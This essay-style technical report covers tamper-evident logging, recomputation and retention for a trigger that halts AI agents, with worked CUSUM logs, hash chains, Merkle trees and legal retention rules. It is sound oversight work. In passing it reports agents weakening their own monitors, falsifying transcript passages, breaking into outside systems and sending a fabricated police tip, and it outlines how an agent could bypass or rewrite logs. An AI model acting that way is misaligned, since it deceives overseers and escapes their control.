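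The record of an override needs the name of the person who authorized it, the reason and an expiry time. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the hacking test could continue, and their advice mattered more to the outcome than the alert did. A log of only the alert would make the monitoring look effective while omitting how staff responded.

Staff are most tempted to drop the records of failed tests. A company that ran 60 tests and filed only the 59 passes would claim a failure probability of at most 5 percent, when the correct bound is nearly 8 percent. The example company numbers every test before it starts, so a deleted failure leaves a number without a result.

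### One halt and one partial test

The following entries come from the slow run described earlier, in which agent 17 made a blocked request every four minutes from 10:00. Rule 12 is the company's CUSUM, which has a limit of 5, subtracts 0.13 a minute and includes the ten-second clause for repeated requests. The missing entry numbers belong to other agents and to heartbeats.

| No. | Time | Written by | Entry |
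|---|---|---|---|
| 5,901 | 10:32:00 | Gateway | Agent 17, blocked request 214 |
| 5,902 | 10:32:01 | Logic | Agent 17, rule 12, total 4.84, no halt |
| 5,938 | 10:35:55 | Gateway | Heartbeat |
| 5,939 | 10:36:00 | Gateway | Agent 17, blocked request 215 |
| 5,940 | 10:36:01 | Logic | Agent 17, rule 12, total 5.32, halt |
| 5,941 | 10:36:01 | Logic | Commands sent to gateway and platform |
| 5,942 | 10:36:03 | Gateway | Agent 17, all connections cut |
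| 5,943 | 10:36:03 | Platform | Command received, agent told to save its work |
| 5,947 | 10:36:31 | Platform | Agent and two related programs ended, keys cancelled |
| 5,966 | 10:38:40 | Verifier | No processes, schedules or traffic; old key refused; pass |

The verifier adds another entry when it repeats its checks 24 hours later. The person who reads the blocked requests and decides whether to restart the agent also adds an entry.

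A partial test with agent 51 leaves a shorter trail. The test program sends one forbidden request every 12 seconds.

| No. | Time | Written by | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,688 | 03:00:00 | Test program | Test 212 begins; halt expected at request 6 and no earlier |
| 1,702 | 03:00:48 | Gateway | Agent 51, fifth blocked request of the test |
| 1,703 | 03:00:48 | Logic | Agent 51, rule 12, total 4.90, no halt |
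| 1,706 | 03:01:00 | Gateway | Agent 51, sixth blocked request of the test |
| 1,707 | 03:01:01 | Logic | Agent 51, rule 12, total 5.87, halt |
| 1,708 | 03:01:02 | Receiver | Stop command for agent 51 acknowledged |
| 1,709 | 03:01:02 | Test program | Test 212 passed |

The program records the expected result before the test so that nobody can change the pass condition afterwards. Entry 1,703 matters as much as entry 1,707, because a trigger that halted agent 51 at the fifth request would be using the wrong limit.

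### How an auditor recomputes a decision

To check the halt of agent 17, the auditor looks up rule 12 and takes the agent's blocked requests from the gateway's entries. The request at 9:30 no longer counts, because the total had fallen back to zero before 10:00. By 10:32 the agent had made nine requests in 32 minutes, and by 10:36 it had made ten in 36 minutes:

9 − 32 × 0.13 = 4.84

10 − 36 × 0.13 = 5.32

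The logic correctly let the agent continue at 10:32 and halted it at 10:36. The gateway's sequence numbers, 214 and 215, are consecutive, so no request is missing between the two.

The auditor can repeat this for the whole fleet without sampling, because fifty agents make about 876,000 blocked requests a year, which an ordinary computer can process in minutes. This produces an independent list of the halts that should have happened, which the auditor can compare with the company's list of actual halts. A halt that appears only on the auditor's list was missed. If a halt appears only on the company's list, someone may have stopped the agent by hand, or the logic may have made an error.

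The auditor should write the program from the text of the rule, since the company's own code would repeat any mistakes it contains. The records also need two times for each request: when it happened and when the trigger logic received it. Without the second, the auditor couldn't tell a slow decision from a quick one based on late data.

Some designers want to make a whole agent system recomputable in this way. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes software that records every event in a log that can only be added to, and derives its current state from that log. Anyone with the log can replay a run and trace each result back to the model call that produced it. To show whether a trigger worked, however, the log would have to be out of the agent's reach, and it would contain only the events that the software captured.

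Recomputation works for the company's trigger because the rule is simple arithmetic, but it doesn't work when an AI model judges whether an agent is dangerous. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in a NIST workshop noted that AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. The model's supplier may also have withdrawn the version that made the judgement. An auditor checking Claude Code's limits of 3 and 20 blocked actions could recount the blocks, but might not be able to reproduce the decision behind each one.

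SC Media's *AI in network detection and response* describes an automated system that isolates part of a company's network because of a model's score. Six hours later, reviewers can't establish which traffic caused the isolation. Every component has worked as designed, but the company has kept neither the score nor the raw traffic records. An operator whose trigger uses a model should therefore save the exact input, the model's version and its score with each decision, so that an auditor can at least read the input and judge whether the score was reasonable.

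### Chained hashes

An auditor's recomputation is reliable only if the records are accurate and complete. Changing 5.32 to 4.32 in entry 5,940 could make a correct halt look like an error, and deleting a few blocked requests could hide a missed halt. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable but doesn't prevent them.

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same string. To chain the log, the software calculates for each entry

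hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. Each hash therefore depends on every entry before it.

A toy version computes each hash by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the new entry and keeping the last three digits. The starting hash is 100, and the entries are 484 and 532 (for the totals 4.84 and 5.32) and 1 (for "halt").

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after 532 becomes 432 |
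|---|---|---|
| 484 | 184 | 184 |
| 532, later 432 | 820 | 720 |
| 1 | 741 | 041 |

Anyone who had noted the final hash, 741, would notice the change. The toy function is easy to defeat, since changing the last entry from 1 to 701 brings the final hash back to 741. With SHA-256, no existing computer could find such a compensating change.

An intruder who controls the log server can change an entry and recalculate all the later hashes, which takes seconds, or delete the last hour of entries. Either way, the hash chain will still be consistent, so the tampering can be detected only if someone keeps a recent hash from the original chain where the intruder can't change it.

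### Merkle trees

With a chain alone, an auditor checking one entry against the final hash needs the hash just before that entry and every entry after it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each of the day's entries, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until one hash, called the root, is left. Browser makers use the same structure in Certificate Transparency to check public logs of website certificates.

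The company's trigger produces about 13,400 entries on a normal day (8,640 heartbeats at ten-second intervals, 2,400 blocked requests and 2,400 decisions). A hash tree with that many entries has 14 levels. To prove that entry 5,940 was in the log, the company provides the entry and 14 hashes. The auditor combines them in order and checks that the result equals the root. A customer can use the same check to confirm that a particular agent was halted, without seeing anything about the other 49 agents.

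If a neighbouring entry is short and predictable, an outsider who receives its hash could work out the text by hashing every likely version, such as "Agent 18, total 1.00, no halt", until one gives the same hash. The company prevents this by adding a random value to each entry before hashing it.

### Trusted timestamps and a second copy

Each hour the company sends the latest root to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time, signs both and returns them. The service does not receive the records. Its signature proves that the records existed by that time, but they could have been written much earlier. The company therefore adds each signed timestamp to the log as the next entry. Since nobody could have known the signature in advance, every later entry in the chain must have been written after it. The two timestamps around an entry show when it was written to within an hour.

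An intruder still has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries before the next timestamp. The company shortens this window by requesting an extra timestamp after each halt. More importantly, the gateway, logic, platform and verifier also send every entry directly to a second store, in an account that neither the agents nor their administrators can use. The senders' keys let them add entries there but not change or delete any. To erase its traces, an agent would have to break into both stores within seconds.

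TechRadar notes that agents have weakened their own monitors, and METR found falsified passages in about 7 percent of the OpenAI transcripts it examined. A hash chain would not have exposed the false text if the agents had written it before the software hashed it. The gateway's entries are better evidence because the agents don't write them.

### Events that nobody recorded

These methods protect what is in the log, but none of them can reveal an event that never entered it. If an agent finds a network route around the gateway, the chain will still be intact, the timestamps will be valid, and the auditor's recalculated totals will match the logic's totals. The same is true if the gateway has misclassified a whole category of requests as permitted.

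A dishonest operator could also write a false entry and have it timestamped on time. Tamper evidence would not prevent this, because it offers some protection only against later changes to the record.

Missing events show up only when someone compares the log with an independent source. For example, the hosting platform measures how much data leaves each agent's machine, and the gateway measures how much arrives. If the agents sent 40 gigabytes in a day and the gateway received 38.5, the other 1.5 may have taken another route. If the two measurements normally differ by 1 percent, the check would miss a leak of less than 0.4 gigabytes, such as a list of passwords.

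The servers that agents connect to also keep identity records, which are records of which key or account logged in where. TechRadar criticises the practices of October 2026 because their monitoring layers leave these records out. The server writes them, so the author treats them as evidence and an agent's report of its own actions as only a claim. The example company could compare its database log-ins with the tasks it gave its agents.

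Artificial events measure how many records get lost on the normal route. The daily partial tests send 2,190 forbidden requests through the gateway in a year. If all of them appear in the log, the log misses at most 0.14 percent of such requests, at 95 percent confidence. An auditor can strengthen this check by sending a few requests at times the company doesn't know. This bound doesn't cover traffic that avoids the gateway.

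### What the agencies advise on logs

In practices published in October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA asked for tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's path, tool use and written reasoning, according to National Law Review. After an incident, operators should preserve these records along with the model's weights and intermediate versions, the environments it ran in and the network logs.

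Operators should also keep records of rejected actions and tool calls. These are easy to overlook because many systems log in detail what a program did but discard the requests it was refused. The example company's trigger counts only refused requests, so without these records the company could not check whether the trigger worked.

The agencies also want people to verify the key facts of an incident, and models from a different family to cross-check them, since a second model may share fewer blind spots with the first. CISA's own logging guide, published in August 2026, treats the output of AI tools as derived data and never as the authoritative record of an event, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026). An auditor can use a model to search large numbers of log entries, but should base the finding on the entries themselves.

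CISA wrote the guide for federal agencies facing ordinary cyberattacks, but much of it applies to triggers. CISA warns that a connected log source can still be useless if its data arrives late, has unreliable time stamps or lacks key details. Summaries may also lack the detail an analyst needs to investigate. If the company kept only the number of blocked requests per hour, it would know that agent 17 made ten between 10:00 and 11:00 but not whether they justified a halt. CISA also advises agencies to check that they can detect degraded logging. For the company, a gap in the entry numbers or a late heartbeat would indicate this.

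The Vanguard USA adds that operators should have independent auditors and evaluators assess their controls and monitoring. But outsiders can only assess records that the operator has kept and is willing to hand over.

On 2 November 2026, NIST published Internal Report 8621 on a May workshop with more than 400 participants (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). Participants wanted common formats for documenting incidents and better ways to preserve evidence, according to ExecutiveGov. They also said that model providers, cloud companies and other vendors may hold the technical records, so customers need contracts that give them audit rights and require vendors to keep evidence. The example company owns its gateway but may rent its hosting platform. Without such a contract, it could prove that the logic ordered a halt but might have to ask a supplier what happened next.

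NIST will examine how logging should change for AI incidents, which could lead to an update of its log-management guide, SP 800-92, according to MeriTalk. NIST has set no deadlines. The guide has had no meaningful update in two decades, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*. A draft revision exists, but according to NIST's *Log Management*, it covers only planning, not the technology for implementing the plans. For some time, operators will need other guidance on how to build a tamper-evident log for a trigger.

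### How long incidents stay hidden

Records are useless if the operator deletes them before anyone knows they matter. The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long it can take to find out.

| Incident | Delay | What the delay measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 9 days | From the start of the break-in until OpenAI linked it to its agents |
| An Anthropic model sends a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police | 72 days | From the message until someone detected it |
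| An OpenAI agent opens non-public files on an Australian government portal | 84 days | From the access until the agency was told |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | About 4 months | From the breach until Google confirmed it |

TechRadar uses the last three delays to argue for longer retention. Infosecurity Magazine gives the dates of the Australian case as 18 June and 10 September, which are 84 days apart. TechRadar attributes the 72-day figure to Anthropic's own account. The figure for Google is the vaguest and matters most for choosing a retention period.

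The delays measure different things. OpenAI may have known about the Australian case before it told the agency, so it took at most 84 days to discover it. The full 84 days mattered to the agency, because it presumably had no reason to save its own logs until OpenAI told it.

TechRadar argues that with a typical retention period of 90 days, logs can be gone before the victim hears of the incident. On these figures, that would have happened only in the Google case. The Australian agency would have had six days left to save its logs, and the Philadelphia police 18. Both margins are uncomfortably short, especially if an investigator wants to know what the agent did in the weeks before the incident.

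The true delays are probably longer than this list suggests, because it includes only discovered incidents. An incident from May 2026 that takes a year to discover would not appear in a count made that October. By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute contained an agent within an hour after its monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Better monitoring can shorten the delay, but an operator shouldn't set its retention period assuming that the monitoring works.

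### Deriving a retention period

A company might run a full test once a year and keep its logs for six months. If the test in month 12 shows that the trigger is broken, the fault may have begun at any time since the last passed test, but the logs from the first six months are gone. At a rate of one hidden failure a year, there is a 62 percent chance that the trigger first broke in those months. In that case, the company can't establish when the fault began or which halts the trigger missed.

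Records must therefore reach back at least to the last passed full test. If the problem comes to light through an incident, they have to reach back further. The incident may have happened months before its discovery, and the last passed test may lie months before the incident. The operator also needs some time to react before the next deletion. The retention period L is

L = T + D + R

where T is the interval between full tests, D is the longest plausible delay before discovery and R is the time it takes to stop the deletion. The next table uses four months (123 days) for D, as in the Google case, and 30 days for R.

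| Full test every | T | D | R | Keep records for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 31 days | 123 days | 30 days | 184 days |
| Half-year | 184 days | 123 days | 30 days | 337 days |
| Year | 365 days | 123 days | 30 days | 518 days |

Testing monthly instead of yearly therefore reduces the time that a fault stays hidden. It also reduces the time that records must be kept from 17 months to six.

The example company tests one working agent every month but halts the whole fleet only every six months. Only the fleet test would show whether the platform can halt many agents at once, so the company uses the middle row and rounds it up to 12 months. If a fleet test is late or fails, the software postpones all deletions until one passes, because the formula assumes T is never longer than planned.

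Companies need to keep test results much longer. With monthly tests, the 59 passes required for a 5 percent bound take nearly five years to collect, so a company that deleted its results after 12 months could never claim that bound.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act sets a minimum retention period for logs from high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider (Article 19) and the organisation that uses the system (Article 26(6)) must keep any logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after placing the system on the market.

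These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An ordinary coding agent probably won't count as high-risk.

Six months of logs is just about enough for an operator with monthly full tests and a four-month discovery delay, but far too little for one that tests yearly. The Act doesn't link log retention to test intervals, so an operator could keep its logs for the minimum period, test once a year and be unable to date most of the faults it found. The phrase "appropriate to the system's purpose" may require longer retention, but operators will probably treat six months as the rule.

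Securities law is stricter. EU investment firms must keep their order and transaction data for five years, so a trading firm that discovers a broken kill function at its yearly validation can still examine every order since the previous validation. US brokers must keep their order and transaction records for three or six years, depending on the type of record, and must keep them easily accessible for the first two. They must also keep the written description of their market-access controls until three years after they stop using it. The equivalent for a trigger is keeping old versions of its rule. For electronic records, US brokers can choose between storage that nobody can overwrite and an audit trail of every change.

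The US government recently shortened the period for which federal agencies must keep logs. In 2021, after several agencies lacked the logs to investigate the SolarWinds espionage campaign, the White House budget office told agencies to keep important logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage. A memorandum of May 2026 replaced this with six months of searchable and 12 months of retrievable data, according to Mondaq. Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026) reports that the budget office had concluded that keeping vast quantities of data without clear use was "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective" for most agencies. The 12 months match the example company's period, although the budget office did not derive them from test intervals.

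The draft of H.R. 9917, the kill-switch bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a company that receives a shutdown order to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the measurements the system sends out while it runs. The draft sets no retention period and doesn't require the company to have kept anything before the order. If the company had deleted its telemetry after 30 days and the order came after 60 days, the company could comply fully while preserving almost nothing of value.

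This gap matters because the draft's definition of an incident includes a system concealing its actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. Investigators can hardly prove concealment without records from before anyone noticed it.

### Privacy, cost and sensitive content

The strongest argument against long retention is that agents' records contain other people's confidential information. A coding agent's transcript may include customers' names, passwords and unpublished source code, and anyone who steals the log gets all of it. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop recognised the conflict between preserving prompts, outputs and tool records and protecting the information in them. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the agencies' practices with their own privacy duties and deletion schedules before an incident.

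Cost is a weaker objection for a fleet of this size. At 200 bytes an entry, the trigger's own records take up about one gigabyte a year. The agents' transcripts take up about 2,630 gigabytes a year, at 720,000 steps a day and an assumed 10 kilobytes a step. If searchable storage costs $2 a gigabyte, an illustrative price, the company pays about $2 for a year of trigger records and $5,300 for a year of transcripts. A company with thousands of agents would pay far more and have good reason to delete or move transcripts early.

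Both objections concern the transcripts much more than the trigger's records, so it makes sense to treat the two differently. CISA's guide likewise separates data that must stay searchable from data that can move to cheaper storage and from evidence that nobody may alter. The company uses these tiers:

| Records | Storage | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked requests, totals, heartbeats, decisions, commands, verifier's results | Searchable for six months, then cheaper storage | 12 months |
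| Agents' transcripts | Encrypted; two people must approve access | 5 months |
| Rule versions, halts, tests, bypasses, overrides, root hashes | Storage that nobody can overwrite | At least 5 years |

Transcripts are kept for five months, which covers the four-month discovery delay plus the 30 days to react. They don't have to go back to the last full test, because the trigger's own records are enough to show whether it worked. Transcripts are needed to explain what an agent was trying to do. If an incident takes longer than five months to surface, the company will know that agent 17 made ten blocked requests and was halted, but may never find out why the agent made them. For that reason, a company whose agents handle more dangerous work than coding might reasonably choose a longer period.

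Even a blocked request can contain sensitive content, since an agent may put a password or a customer's name into the address it tries to reach. The company therefore stores a keyed hash of each address in the trigger's records instead of the address itself. Outsiders who don't have the key can't reproduce the hash by guessing addresses. The auditor can still see whether two requests within ten seconds went to the same address. If the company hashes its list of approved addresses with the same key, the auditor can also check that the blocked address was not on it.

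When the trigger halts an agent, a full test fails or an outsider reports a problem, the software automatically suspends scheduled deletion of the records of the agents concerned, including their transcripts. A named person must then decide within 30 days what to keep and for how long. Without that deadline, 28 false halts a year would gradually create a permanent store of everything the halted agents had read.

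The company can delete transcripts without losing tamper evidence because the hash chain doesn't need the original text. It encrypts each transcript with a separate key and puts only the hash of the encrypted file into the log. When the five months are over, it destroys the key and the file. The hash stays in the log, so the chain can still be verified. An auditor can confirm that a transcript existed and that the company deleted it on schedule, but nobody can read it any more.
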